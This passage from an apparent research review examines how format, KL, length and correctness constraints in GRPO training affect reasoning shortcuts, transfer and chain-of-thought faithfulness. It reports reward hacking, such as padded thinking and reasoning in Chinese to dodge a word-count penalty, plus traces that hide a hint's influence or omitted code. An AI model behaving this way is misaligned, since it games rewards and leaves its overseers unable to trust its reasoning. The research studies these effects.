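where $a$ is the midpoint of the two training variances and $b$ is half the gap between them. If the training variances are 1 and 3 and the test variance is 2, the error is 0.11 with two steps and 0.004 with four. With more steps, the solution gets closer to gradient descent, a general method that doesn't depend on the particular variances used in training.

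### Making the shortcut costly

In real training, a constraint rarely rules out a shortcut, but a penalty can discourage it. Xue and colleagues analyse a model whose output is the sum of two parts. The structured part works about as well on new data as on the training data, while the shortcut part fits the training data but fails on new data. Training minimises the error plus a penalty on both parts.

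In the numerical example, the correct answer is twice an input of +1 or −1. The structured part can multiply its input by at most 1.1 per step, so for an input of +1 it can reach 1.1 after one step and 2.14 after eight. The shortcut part memorises a separate answer for each of 128 training inputs.

With one step, the structured part can't reach 2, so the shortcut memorises what is left over on the training inputs. The memorised answers don't help on new inputs, where the average squared error is at least 0.81. With eight steps, the structured part can fit everything by itself, at about 1/430 of the penalty for memorising, and the error on new inputs is at most 0.056. The training error stays below 0.006 in both cases, so the change is almost impossible to detect from it.

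This result depends on the penalty falling mainly on the shortcut. Xue and colleagues suggest that KL penalties and clipping have this effect in reinforcement learning, but they didn't test this and kept the weight of the KL penalty at 0.001 throughout. They concede that the benefit may disappear when a shortcut looks natural enough to escape the penalty.

### Larger token budgets in maths training

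The same researchers first looked for the effect in looped transformers, which apply one block of the network repeatedly. The models had to follow a chain of four jumps back through a sequence of symbols. The researchers trained them on sequences where the positions visited added up to an even number and held out those with an odd total. Accuracy on the even sequences was nearly 100 per cent with about two passes through the block, while accuracy on the odd ones kept improving up to about 44 passes.

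They then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on polynomial equations, rewarding only correct answers, and varied the completion limit between 128 and 4,096 tokens. In one question, the model must find the largest root of $144x^3-276x^2-104x-9$ as a fraction in lowest terms, then multiply its numerator by its denominator. The root is 9/4, so the answer is 36. The untrained topic was evaluating expressions with several different arithmetic operations.

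The main measure was how often at least one of ten attempts was correct, averaged over three random seeds. On polynomials, accuracy peaked at a training limit of 256 tokens and dipped slightly with larger limits. On arithmetic, it rose steadily up to the 4,096-token limit. The pattern was the same when every model could write up to 4,096 tokens in the test, so running out of tokens in the test doesn't alone explain the results of the models trained with small limits.

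The training curves suggest how the models differed. With limits of 128 and 256 tokens, reward stayed near zero at first, then rose just as completions suddenly shortened. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, completions grew throughout training.

One problem was to find the smallest root of $5x^3+13x^2+4x-4$, whose roots are −2, −1 and 2/5. The model trained with 128 tokens wrote only the boxed answer. The model trained with 256 tokens listed the roots as −4, −2 and 1/2, then called −2 the smallest. The model trained with 4,096 tokens tested candidate roots, divided the polynomial and solved the remaining quadratic. All three gave the correct final answer, so they would have received the same final-answer reward.

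This is good evidence that accuracy on the trained topic can level off while accuracy on another topic is still improving, but weaker evidence for the proposed explanation. The held-out topic was arithmetic, and the model with the largest budget practised a lot of arithmetic while substituting candidate roots into polynomials. Practice alone could explain much of the gain. Each topic had only 100 test questions, so the slight dip on polynomials may be chance.

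A larger token budget also allows longer reasoning but does not require it, so a model can still answer in one line. The puzzle and the looped transformers, by contrast, fix the number of steps. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a tight limit hurts than that requiring longer reasoning helps. It gives developers a reason not to choose the smallest limit at which accuracy on the training topic levels off.

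### Rewarding a minimum length

*Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection* describes a reward that does push for longer reasoning. The researchers trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking to classify memes, first by imitating reasoning traces from GPT-4.1 and then with GRPO. For a trace of length $L$, the thinking-length reward was

$$R_{\text{think}}=\begin{cases}1 & L\ge 150\\ e^{-(L-150)^2/5000} & L<150\end{cases}$$

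A trace of length 100 earns 0.61, one of length 50 earns 0.14 and an empty one earns almost nothing. Length beyond 150 earns no further reward, so the term does not encourage padding. This length reward had a weight of 0.10 in the total, compared with 0.35 for the correct label.

The reward stopped the traces from shrinking but had only a small effect on classification. The table compares GRPO with and without the reward on detecting hate in English memes and propaganda in Arabic memes. Macro-F1 combines precision and recall and gives rare classes the same weight as common ones.

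| Dataset and measure | Without length reward | With length reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful Memes, accuracy | 81.2% | 82.0% |
| Hateful Memes, macro-F1 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| ArMeme, accuracy | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| ArMeme, macro-F1 | 0.577 | 0.597 |

The accuracy changes amount to 16 more correct answers out of 2,000 on the English set and about three fewer out of 1,134 on the Arabic one. The gain in macro-F1 on ArMeme is larger, but the two rarest classes have only 56 and 57 test memes, so a few answers can shift the score. Each result comes from a single seed. The study's significance tests compare the trained models with their versions before reinforcement learning, so they don't show whether the length reward itself made a difference.

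There is also little evidence that the reasoning helped much on the Arabic memes. A model that started with empty thinking sections reached 72.8 per cent accuracy and a macro-F1 of 0.579 after GRPO without the length reward, about the same as the model that had first imitated reasoning traces. All the tests used the same kinds of memes as the training, so they don't measure transfer.

### Tying the answer's length to the thinking

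Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), a separate team from the one behind *SimpleRL-Zoo*, used a different length rule in *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains*. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen3-14B-Base on a mixture of maths, science and open-ended requests such as writing tasks. No program can check an open-ended answer, so another language model scored it. That model tended to give long answers higher scores, and in early runs the answers grew longer while the thinking sections barely changed.

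The researchers therefore penalised answers that were much longer than the thinking before them. If $y$ is the length of the answer minus the length of the thinking, in tokens, the penalty is

$$R=\begin{cases}0 & y\le 512\\ -\dfrac{y-512}{1536} & 512<y\le 2048\\ -1 & y>2048\end{cases}$$

They doubled this penalty before adding it to a quality score between −5 and 5. It did not apply to answers up to 512 tokens longer than the model's thinking, but it lowered the total by a full point when the answer was 1,280 tokens longer. A second penalty applied to any answer over 1,024 tokens, however long the thinking.

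With the penalties, thinking and answers grew longer together, and the answers were shorter than in the run without penalties. The comparison covers only length, so it can't show whether the extra thinking improved the answers. The finished models did well on maths, science and writing benchmarks, but they also differed from the competing models in their training data and reward.

A model can also satisfy such a rule by padding its thinking. Zeng and colleagues kept the penalties but trained only on open-ended requests, and after about 50 steps both sections began to grow abnormally fast. They stopped the run at around step 150 and attributed the growth to reward hacking. Adding maths and science questions prevented this, perhaps because a verifier could check their answers.

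Length rules thus preserve the length of a trace more reliably than the reasoning in it. In Kwiatkowski and colleagues' experiments on proofs, too, a penalty for short traces kept traces from shrinking but made the reference answers less likely.

### Making correctness a requirement

Another approach sets no minimum length for the model's output, provided that its answers stay correct. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, set a target failure rate for each requirement and adjust the requirement's weight during training, raising it when the model fails more often than the target and lowering it when the model fails less often. The weights always sum to 1, so the main reward loses weight when the model keeps failing a requirement.

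The advantage of completion $i$ is

$$A_i=\lambda_R Z_{R,i}-\sum_k \lambda_k Z_{k,i}$$

where $Z_{R,i}$ is its main reward and $Z_{k,i}$ its failure on requirement $k$, each standardised within the group, and the $\lambda$s are the weights.

If the developer adds up the raw rewards and then standardises the total, as ordinary GRPO does, each reward's influence depends on how much it varies within the group. For example, if the correctness reward has a standard deviation of 0.2 and the brevity reward has one of 0.4, brevity has twice the influence of correctness when they are weighted equally. Standardising each reward before adding them up removes this distortion.

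Girgis and colleagues tested the method on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The main reward favoured short completions, and the requirements were a correct answer, the right format and a whole number. The table compares the method with GDPO, which also standardises each reward separately, on three sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct.

| Model size | GDPO: tokens, accuracy | Constrained GRPO: tokens, accuracy |
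|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 297, 62.9% | 293, 71.2% |
| 3 billion | 330, 77.0% | 350, 80.2% |
| 7 billion | 127, 76.8% | 257, 88.7% |

The largest model shows most clearly how requiring correctness can protect reasoning. Under GDPO, its completions became so short that it scored no better than the model less than half its size. With the requirement, it wrote twice as much and scored about 12 points higher. A version of constrained GRPO that standardised only the total averaged 120 tokens and scored 73.1 per cent, so the requirement did not work well without the change in the formula.

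The smallest model's results need another explanation, since its accuracy rose by eight points with almost no change in length. The comparison also lacks a run of plain GRPO with no reward for brevity, which might have kept the reasoning without any requirement. All the questions came from GSM8K, so the comparison doesn't test whether the protected reasoning helps on other tasks.

### A direct comparison on altered driving scenes

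The same study does directly compare constrained and unconstrained GRPO under changed conditions, but in driving. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model to plan a car's path. The model had to avoid causing collisions, stay in the drivable area and drive in the right direction, each at least 99 per cent of the time. The main reward covered things like progress and comfort.

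The models were tested on real scenes that weren't in the training set, and on synthetic scenes in which the car started from a disturbed position and had to recover. The score runs from 0 to 1.

| Training | Real scenes | Altered scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.651 | 0.444 |
| GRPO, equal fixed weights | 0.490 | 0.370 |
| GRPO, tuned fixed weights | 0.623 | 0.385 |
| Constrained GRPO | 0.774 | 0.516 |
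| Constrained PPO | 0.737 | 0.536 |

Constrained GRPO improved the model on both real and altered scenes, while unconstrained GRPO made it worse on both, even with tuned weights. The constrained version's advantage over the tuned unconstrained one was 0.151 on real scenes and 0.131 on altered ones, so most of the benefit carried over.

This result differs from the three-point puzzle, where the constraint helps only outside the training data. The score for a scene drops to zero if the car breaks any safety requirement, so constrained training directly targeted what the test measured. The unconstrained models made more progress along the route but left the road more often. The requirements concerned driving behaviour, not written reasoning, and the task was still driving. The result supports using explicit requirements for things that matter in the test, but it is only indirect evidence about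 constraints on reasoning.

Sanyal and colleagues' comparison of strict and permissive format rewards comes closer to the question, but neither run rewarded correctness alone.

### What a KL penalty preserves

A KL penalty is the most common constraint in this kind of training, and there is a simple argument that it should protect reasoning. Ni, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?*, start from the solution that maximises the average reward minus the penalty:

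$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto q(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $q$ is the starting model, $y$ is a completion to the prompt $x$, $R$ is its reward and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty.

Every correct completion has the same reward, so the formula multiplies their probabilities by the same factor and keeps the ratios between them as they were in the starting model. Suppose that 9 per cent of the starting model's completions reason their way to the right answer, 1 per cent give it without reasoning and 90 per cent are wrong. At the optimum, nine in ten correct completions still contain the reasoning. Without the penalty, a model that always gave the right answer without reasoning would be an equally good solution.

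The penalty also preserves shortcuts, so if most of the starting model's correct answers come from a shortcut, most correct answers at the optimum will too. It no longer protects reasoning if another reward, such as one for brevity, favours the bare answer strongly enough.

The size of $\beta$ cancels out of the ratio, so in theory any positive weight would work. In practice, training stops before it reaches the optimum, and a weak penalty may have little effect by then. Zhao and colleagues found that a stronger penalty preserved more variety in solution styles, which fits this account.

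There is much less evidence about held-out tasks. Sanyal and colleagues compared two KL penalty weights, but only on training measures. Xue and colleagues measured transfer, as did Ni and colleagues, but neither group varied the weight. Zeng and colleagues removed the penalty altogether. None of these experiments can show whether a stronger penalty improves results on held-out tasks.

A proper test would be to train the same model with several penalty weights and compare the versions on untrained topics once they reach the same training accuracy. Comparing them after the same number of steps would be misleading, because a strong penalty slows all learning.

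### The rival explanation: overlap with pretraining

Ni and colleagues argue that transfer depends on how much the new task overlaps with what the model saw in pretraining. On this view, GRPO makes existing abilities more reliable, and a model can't transfer an ability it never had.

Their theorem follows from the same optimum. If the starting model answers a question correctly with probability $Q$, the trained model does so with probability

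$$\frac{Qa}{1-Q+Qa},\qquad a=e^{1/\beta}$$

With $\beta=0.5$, a starting accuracy of 1 per cent rises to only 7 per cent, 27 per cent rises to 73 per cent, and 90 per cent rises to 98.5 per cent. The gain is largest for intermediate starting accuracies, where the model has some ability and room to improve. A starting accuracy of zero stays at zero.

With the penalties that developers use, the formula sets almost no limit. At DeepSeekMath's weight of 0.04, an answer with a starting probability of one in ten billion would reach 88 per cent at the optimum. In practice, GRPO would struggle to reach that optimum because it would almost never sample such an answer. The theorem also treats each prompt separately, so it can't predict how training on one task changes performance on another through the network they share.

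The experiments are more convincing. Ni and colleagues trained transformers with about 45 million parameters from scratch, so they could control exactly what was in each model's training data. Each task was to replace every symbol in a short string according to a fixed map, rotate the string, or do several such operations in a row.

Models that had seen only one-step and two-step tasks in pretraining scored zero on three-step tasks, even after GRPO. Once pretraining included some three-step tasks, GRPO on two-step tasks also improved accuracy on three-step ones, though GRPO on one-step tasks did not. Similarly, models that had practised replacing and rotating only separately scored zero when they had to do one after the other, and GRPO didn't help. When 2.5 per cent of the pretraining data combined the two operations, accuracy reached 75 per cent, and GRPO could then add up to 10 points in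 one of the two orders.

The rule had one exception. Models pretrained only on two-step and three-step tasks improved by 6 points on one-step tasks after GRPO on those tasks. Ni and colleagues point out that every longer task includes a single step. So overlap can include shared components as well as the same kind of question.

Results from larger models are consistent with this but harder to interpret. GRPO improved Qwen2.5-7B by 31.2 points on a maths test and 5.2 points on a test of drug knowledge, while it improved Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by 1.4 and 16.7 points on the same tests. Differences in pretraining could explain the contrast, but so could format learning, since only the Llama model was already instruction-tuned.

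Every run in Xue and colleagues' experiment began from the same model, so overlap alone can't explain why different token limits led to different results. Overlap may explain why arithmetic benefited, since the starting model already knew arithmetic and could use it on polynomials. Pretraining may determine which solutions a model can find, and training conditions influence which of them it learns.

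An experiment could separate the effect of pretraining overlap from that of the constraint by pretraining several small models on different amounts of the held-out task, training each with and without a constraint on its reasoning, and then testing them on that task. If only overlap matters, both versions of each model should do equally well. If the constraint also matters, the constrained version should do better, at least when the model has learned something relevant in pretraining.

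## Constraints that shorten reasoning on purpose

A length penalty makes longer completions score lower. Developers use it to save computation, but it can also help test whether brevity itself leads models to take shortcuts. If it did, shortening their reasoning should make them worse at problems that require reasoning. The outcome depends heavily on which completions the penalty covers and when training stops.

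### Which completions to penalise

The simplest penalty applies to every completion. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, tested the reward

$$r=c-0.3\,\frac{\ell}{L}$$

where $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $\ell$ is the number of reasoning tokens and $L$ is the most the model may write. (They also added a format reward.)

Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, penalise only correct completions. A wrong answer gets 0 and a correct one gets

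$$r=1-\frac{\alpha}{1+e^{-(\ell-m)/s}}$$

where $m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the lengths of the correct completions to the same question. The fraction rises from 0 for very short completions to $\alpha$ for very long ones. As long as $\alpha$ is below 1, a long correct answer still earns more than a wrong one.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization*, Li, Duo and colleagues (2026) penalize length only on problems the model has mastered, meaning that every completion in the group is correct. On those problems, completions up to the median length keep the full reward of 1. Above the median, the reward falls linearly to 0 for the longest completion.

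### How a penalty can reward giving up

Suppose a model writes four completions of 100, 400, 700 and 1,000 tokens, and the limit is 1,000. The table gives their GRPO advantages when the penalty applies to every completion.

| Completion | All four wrong | Only the longest correct |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | +1.34 | −0.32 |
| 400 tokens | +0.45 | −0.57 |
| 700 tokens | −0.45 | −0.82 |
| 1,000 tokens | −1.34 | +1.70 |

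If all four completions are wrong, training strongly reinforces the shortest one. Without the length penalty, this group would have had no effect on training. As with small format rewards, a weight of 0.003 gives the same advantages as 0.3 in such a group. If one completion is correct, the shortest wrong one gets a negative advantage, but a much milder one than the wrong completion that took 700 tokens.

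A rule can have this effect even if it never gives a wrong answer a bonus. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the rule used to train Moonshot's Kimi 1.5, in which length can raise or lower the reward for a correct answer but can only lower it for a wrong one. In the all-wrong group, the length terms are 0, 0, −0.17 and −0.5, and the advantages are +0.82, +0.82, 0 and −1.63, so the two short wrong answers still get positive advantages.

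With a penalty on correct answers alone, four wrong answers all get 0 and the model learns nothing from them.

Lee and colleagues blame much of the collapse they saw in training on groups in which every answer is wrong. The problem is that the advantages in these groups don't shrink as the answers become similar in length, so a difference of one token can count as much as a difference of a thousand. Lee and colleagues argue that the advantages grow without limit, but that can't be right, since in their own example of two wrong answers the advantages are always +1 and −1.

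Their experiment does show a collapse. When they trained Qwen3-1.7B on maths for 1,200 steps with the length penalty applied to every completion, its accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 88.8 to 68.0 per cent and its average output fell from 5,553 tokens to 561. When they rewarded correctness and format but not length, accuracy was still 88.8 per cent after 1,000 steps, and the average output was 4,091 tokens.

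### Collapse when wrong answers are spared

Sparing wrong answers doesn't reliably prevent the collapse. Lee and colleagues ran one correct-only reward twice, with different random seeds. One run ended at 84.4 per cent and 2,255 tokens, the other at 59.6 per cent and 591 tokens. They also tested a published method, GRPO-LEAD, which by the formula they print gives every wrong answer −1 whatever its length. It ended at 55.8 per cent. So their conclusion that penalising wrong answers is the main cause looks too strong. (They varied that penalty separately as well, but the printed formula for those runs penalises short wrong answers most, so it is hard to know what the runs tested.)

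Dai, Liu and Si (2025), in *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Reasoning*, saw a similar collapse when they trained Qwen3-8B with Arora and Zanette's form of reward and $\alpha=0.2$. Accuracy began to fall after about 40 steps. Their remedy for the collapse is GRPO-λ. The table shows accuracy in per cent, and the average is over five benchmarks.

| Training | Length | Average | GSM8K | AIME 2024 |
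|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 81.9 | 95.4 | 74.1 |
| Length penalty, before the collapse | 55% | 81.9 | 95.4 | 71.9 |
| Length penalty, after the collapse | 10% | 68.5 | 94.6 | 32.1 |
| GRPO-λ | 53% | 83.4 | 95.5 | 74.4 |

The collapsed model still solved nearly all of the school maths problems in GSM8K, using about 250 tokens per problem instead of 2,370. On AIME it lost more than half its accuracy, which a developer who tested only on GSM8K would have missed.

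The reward partly explains this. A long correct answer always scores higher than a wrong one, but a model can still raise its average reward by giving up some accuracy for shorter completions. Suppose its long completions are one standard deviation above the average length and right 90 per cent of the time, and its short ones are one standard deviation below and right 82 per cent of the time. With $\alpha=0.2$, the average reward is 0.768 for the long completions and 0.776 for the short ones. Once the model has shifted to the short ones, the average length is lower, and the model can again raise its reward by giving up accuracy for still shorter completions.

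GRPO makes this worse because it divides by the standard deviation of rewards within a group, so when every answer is correct, even a tiny length penalty gets full weight. Arora and Zanette skipped this division, which keeps the penalty in proportion. After 100 training steps, their 7-billion-parameter model's output was 30 per cent shorter on MATH, with a loss of about one point of accuracy, and half as long on GSM8K, with similar accuracy. Skipping the division may be why they avoided a collapse, though nobody in these studies tested that directly.

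GRPO-λ, from Dai and colleagues, ranks the groups in each batch by their share of correct answers and applies the length penalty only to the top fifth. The other groups get the ordinary reward of 1 or 0. Accuracy held for the 100 steps they report. But before training with the plain penalty collapsed, its average was only 1.5 points lower at a similar length. GRPO-λ also penalises a fifth as many groups per step, so it may have only delayed the collapse.

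Lee and colleagues adjust the strength of the penalty instead. They weaken it when recent accuracy has dropped by two points or more and otherwise strengthen it slowly, and they compare each answer's length with a running average for the model's correct answers. With this method, Qwen3-1.7B kept an accuracy of 88.4 per cent on MATH-500 while using 62 per cent fewer tokens, although accuracy on the hardest problems fell from 78.4 to 74.6 per cent. These results come from a single run, and their paired runs show how much the random seed can affect results.

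In the clearest case of a length reward producing bare answers, Wang, Li and colleagues trained Llama3.1-8B with a reward that varies with length along a cosine curve. Its average output fell to 9.1 tokens, only enough for a boxed answer. Average accuracy was 9.5 per cent, against 15.9 per cent for plain GRPO. The 9.5 per cent overstates the model's ability, because one of the five benchmarks is multiple choice and the model's 25.8 per cent there is about what guessing would give. On the four maths benchmarks, it averaged about 5 per cent, against about 12 per cent for plain GRPO.

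With the same kind of reward, Qwen2.5-7B's output shrank sharply while its reward kept rising. Wang, Li and colleagues call this memorisation and show the model giving only a boxed answer to an inequality problem. That answer is correct and the question is easy, so the example could equally show harmless efficiency. The benchmarks are better evidence because average accuracy was 33.7 per cent, compared with 39.3 per cent for plain GRPO.

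More moderate shortening can help. Nohara and colleagues compared several length-control methods on maths and code and found that accuracy peaked at an intermediate length. But the model's most common answer to a question kept getting more accurate as outputs grew longer. Long reasoning still led the model towards the right answer, but its individual attempts varied more.

### Penalising only mastered problems

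Li and colleagues trained Xiaomi's reasoning model MiMo-7B-RL on 113,000 maths problems, with eight completions for each. Problems the model had already mastered made up a tenth of each batch, and the rest trained it for correctness alone. The drawbacks grew as training continued.

| Training step | Reduction in length | Drop in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 170 | 18.8% | 0.3 |
| 260 | 28.4% | 1.5 |
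| 330 | 34.2% | 2.5 |
| 385 | 37.5% | 2.7 |

The method is reported to cut length by 20 to 40 per cent with comparable or higher accuracy. "Comparable" is fair for these runs, but the gains on the competition problems came after another round of ordinary training, by which time most of the length had returned. For example, Qwen3-30B-A3B's reasoning traces became 21 per cent shorter in 15 steps of compression. After two rounds of compression and recovery, its accuracy was over a point higher than at the start, but its traces were only 3 per cent shorter.

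The more important result for shortcuts is what happened outside maths. Li and colleagues tested a checkpoint that had lost three points on AIME.

| Benchmark | Change in score (points) | Change in length |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (maths) | −0.8 | −41.6% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | −0.4 | −34.8% |
| MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | +1.1 | −33.4% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | +0.9 | −22.8% |
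| LiveCodeBench (code) | +3.7 | −31.8% |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | −1.3 | −22.1% |

The model had learned to write less on every kind of task, with little loss of accuracy. If it had learned to skip necessary reasoning, its accuracy on science and logic should have dropped much further. Accuracy on code rose because about 18 per cent of the answers had previously run past the length limit and now fitted within it.

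The shortening also carried over to agent tasks in a much larger model. Li and colleagues shortened the reasoning of MiMo-V2-Flash, which has 309 billion parameters, on maths, code and logic problems without tools. On SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, its average number of rounds of work then fell from 110 to 96, and its score fell from 73.4 to 72.3.

Even with this method, the model collapsed when training went on too long. In every over-compression test, it ended up giving wrong answers with no reasoning. Collapse came sooner when problems the model had already mastered made up more of the batch. Li and colleagues therefore stop training when accuracy starts a sustained decline.

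They explain the collapse as the model deliberately getting problems wrong to avoid the length penalty, but their formula doesn't support this. The longest correct answer gets a reward of 0, the same as a wrong one, and every other correct answer gets more. When all eight answers in a group are wrong, every advantage is zero, so training can't reinforce failing.

A more likely cause is that the test for mastery is noisy. A model that solves a problem 90 per cent of the time will get all eight completions right in 43 per cent of groups, and from those groups it learns only to write shorter completions. If it then makes more mistakes because its completions are shorter, it can lose the ability to solve harder problems at all. Once every completion fails, the reward does nothing to restore that ability.

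### Side effects in Qwen3-4B

Benchmarks can miss changes in how a model works. Two researchers looked for such changes in Qwen3-4B after training it on maths with Arora and Zanette's reward, again without dividing by the standard deviation. The training cut its output to as little as 15 per cent of the original length, but they saw no collapse.

The trained model took more shortcuts than the original. In one test, both had to count the spelling mistakes in a 2,500-token text that contained only one. The original model checked the text word by word and was right 94 per cent of the time. The trained model was right 84 per cent of the time, and in half of its failures it had checked whole paragraphs at once. With 100 attempts per model, the gap is unlikely to be chance, but the result isn't conclusive. When asked to work step by step, the trained model went back to checking word by word, so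 it still had the skill but no longer used it by default.

Another test required moving a method out of a class and returning the complete code. The most compressed model moved the method correctly but often left out the unchanged methods that came after it. When the researchers reordered the code so that a later method also needed editing, performance recovered fully, which showed that the model was skipping only the copying. Its reasoning trace contained no mention of the omission, so someone reading the trace would not have known that code was missing.

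More surprisingly, faithfulness rose as the reasoning got shorter, in Qwen3-4B and in two other models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. The researchers gave each model multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a professor's opinion, and picked out the cases where it switched to the hinted answer. They counted a trace as faithful if it presented the hint as a reason for the answer. Short traces were often more faithful to begin with, but in Qwen3-4B that accounted for less than half of the rise in faithfulness.

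Whether a stronger length penalty appears to reduce faithfulness depends on how faithfulness is measured. In Arora and Zanette's trained models, faithfulness seemed to fall when measured by searching traces for words like "professor", but rose when a judge model assessed whether the answer depended on the hint. A trace that mentions the professor but claims to ignore the advice counts as faithful only by the first measure.

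The researchers concluded that none of the side effects was critically bad, which seems reasonable for the behaviours they tested. They also found blunter refusals of requests involving fraud, and no clear change in 100 ordinary chats.

### Three methods compared on three models

OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025) lists length penalties among the reasons to expect that reasoning traces will become harder to monitor. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, tested this with three ways of shortening reasoning, all trained on competition maths:

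- ThinkPrune cuts completions off at a fixed limit, so it works like the small training window described earlier.
- L1 puts a target length in the prompt and penalises every completion for missing it in either direction.
- The group penalty is the Kimi rule.

They measured faithfulness by how well a trace helps another model predict answers to related questions. If the predictor is right with probability $a_0$ without the trace and $a_1$ with it, the score is

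$$\frac{a_1-a_0}{1-a_0}$$

For the untrained Olmo3-7B, the trace raised the predictor's accuracy from 64.2 to 77.9 per cent, which is 38.4 per cent of the possible improvement. Each table cell gives accuracy on MATH-500, then faithfulness, both in per cent.

| Method | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Olmo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92, 29.8 | 89, 32.7 | 92, 38.4 |
| ThinkPrune | 91, 29.6 | 93, 29.0 | 93, 38.5 |
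| Group penalty | 91, 33.1 | 90, 23.0 | 90, 29.7 |
| L1, target of 1,000 tokens | 70, 26.4 | 75, 24.3 | 71, 21.3 |

Counting two other L1 targets, faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of 15 cases. The change in faithfulness correlated much more strongly with the change in the model's consistency, meaning how often it gave the same answer when asked again (0.87), than with length (0.46). Before L1 training, Olmo3-7B based its diabetes predictions almost entirely on blood glucose. After training, its traces still named glucose as the main factor, but its answers no longer followed glucose reliably.

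The same experiment provides the best evidence that brevity alone doesn't ruin reasoning. After training with the group penalty, Olmo3-7B averaged 1,467 tokens per trace on MATH-500, with 90 per cent accuracy. After L1 training with a target of 3,000 tokens, its traces were about as long, at 1,422 tokens, but its accuracy was 67 per cent. The group penalty also applies to wrong answers, but it didn't cause a collapse here, perhaps because Lewis-Lim and colleagues chose checkpoints by their accuracy on a validation set.

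Monitoring scores fell less than faithfulness scores. Lewis-Lim and colleagues added a cue that changed the model's answer, then asked a monitor whether the trace revealed the cue's influence. When the cue was a user's own views, no trained model scored more than 0.08 below its starting point on a scale from 0 to 1. When it was a misleading remark in a medical question, such as a claim that most colleagues favour a certain answer, most models' scores fell by 0.1 or less. L1 with a target of 512 tokens was the exception, lowering scores by more than 0.2 on all three models and from 0.87 to 0.62 on Qwen3-4B. Some of these short traces left out the cue. Others mentioned it only as agreeing with a conclusion the model claimed to have reached on medical grounds.

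These results conflict less with the Qwen3-4B experiment than they seem to, because the two studies use "faithfulness" differently. Lewis-Lim and colleagues call admitting to a hint "monitorability", and they mostly found little change in it, whereas the two researchers found an improvement. The remaining difference could come from the reward, since one experiment penalised only correct answers and the other never did, or from the hints. The model also matters, since the group penalty raised Lewis-Lim and colleagues' faithfulness score on Qwen3-8B but lowered it by almost ten points on Qwen3-4B.

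Lewis-Lim and colleagues also cite two earlier tests with different results. In one, a penalty on traces above a fixed length made models harder to monitor on toy tasks. In the other, a penalty on the number of words had no consistent effect on monitoring, but the models learned to avoid the penalty by reasoning in Chinese, presumably because Chinese doesn't put spaces between words.

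## Constraints that tie the answer to the reasoning

A length rule controls how much a model writes, but the model can satisfy it with text that doesn't affect its answer. Researchers have therefore tried constraining what the answer can depend on. These constraints are meant to route information from the question to the answer through the reasoning trace, so that a shortcut either stops working or shows up in the text. They often make shortcuts easier to see, but there is much weaker evidence that they improve performance on held-out tasks.

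### The path from prompt to answer

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, divide a response into a prompt $P$, a trace $C$ and an answer $A$. In faithful reasoning, everything the answer takes from the prompt passes through the trace ($P\to C\to A$). In a shortcut, information passes directly from the prompt to the answer ($P\to A$), as when a hint changes the answer but the trace doesn't mention it. Agents may be especially prone to shortcuts because a long prompt can point directly to the next action, as *Where Do CoT Training Gains Land in LLM based Agents?* (2026) notes.

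Jia and colleagues set three requirements for a faithful trace:

- Sufficiency: the trace settles the answer, so the uncertainty that remains, $H(A\mid C)$, is low.
- Completeness: once the trace is known, the prompt gives almost no further information about the answer, or $I(P;A\mid C)\approx0$.
- Necessity: changing the trace changes the answer.

The first and last resemble Yu and colleagues' measures of sufficiency and causal importance, but completeness is new. A trace is incomplete if, for example, it reaches 36 but the model answers 42 because a hint gave that answer.

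To measure sufficiency, the researchers ask how uncertain a separate model is about the answer after reading the trace. For the other two requirements they use gradients. Let $\mathcal{L}_A$ be the loss on the answer and $e_t$ the vector that represents token $t$ at the model's input. Then

$$g_t=\left\|\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_A}{\partial e_t}\right\|$$

measures how strongly a small change to that token would affect the answer. The prompt's share of the total should be low and the trace's share high. If the values of $g_t$ add up to 30 over the prompt, 60 over the trace and 10 over the answer, the shares are 0.3 and 0.6. These are sums over tokens, so a longer trace can get a larger share even if none of its tokens matters more than before.

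To check the entropy and gradient measures, Jia and colleagues compared two models on science questions where a hint had changed the model's answer. According to judge models, Qwen3-8B's traces acknowledged the hint in 89.4 per cent of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B's in 54.3 per cent. The entropy and gradient measures ranked the models in the same order as these rates. An alternative measure of necessity, based on how far the answer's probabilities move when the trace is hidden, ranked them in the opposite order. This is a weak test, since a meaningless measure would rank two models correctly half the time.

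### Four changes to the GRPO update

Jia and colleagues then tried four ways of training models to use the longer path. All four keep GRPO's sampling, rewards and advantages, and alter only the update:

- The update mask hides the prompt from the answer tokens while the loss is computed.
- The gradient mask lets the answer tokens see the prompt, but sends no learning signal back through those connections.
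- CoT Gradient lets only the positions in the trace change the model's weights.
- FACT disturbs the model's internal representation of the prompt in the direction that hurts most, and trains the model to cope with the disturbance.

CoT Gradient works inside each linear layer, which multiplies its inputs $X$ by a weight matrix $W$ and adds a constant $b$. Let $m$ be 1 at trace positions and 0 everywhere else. The layer becomes

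$$Y=(X\odot m)\,W+(X\odot(1-m))\,\mathrm{sg}(W)+b$$

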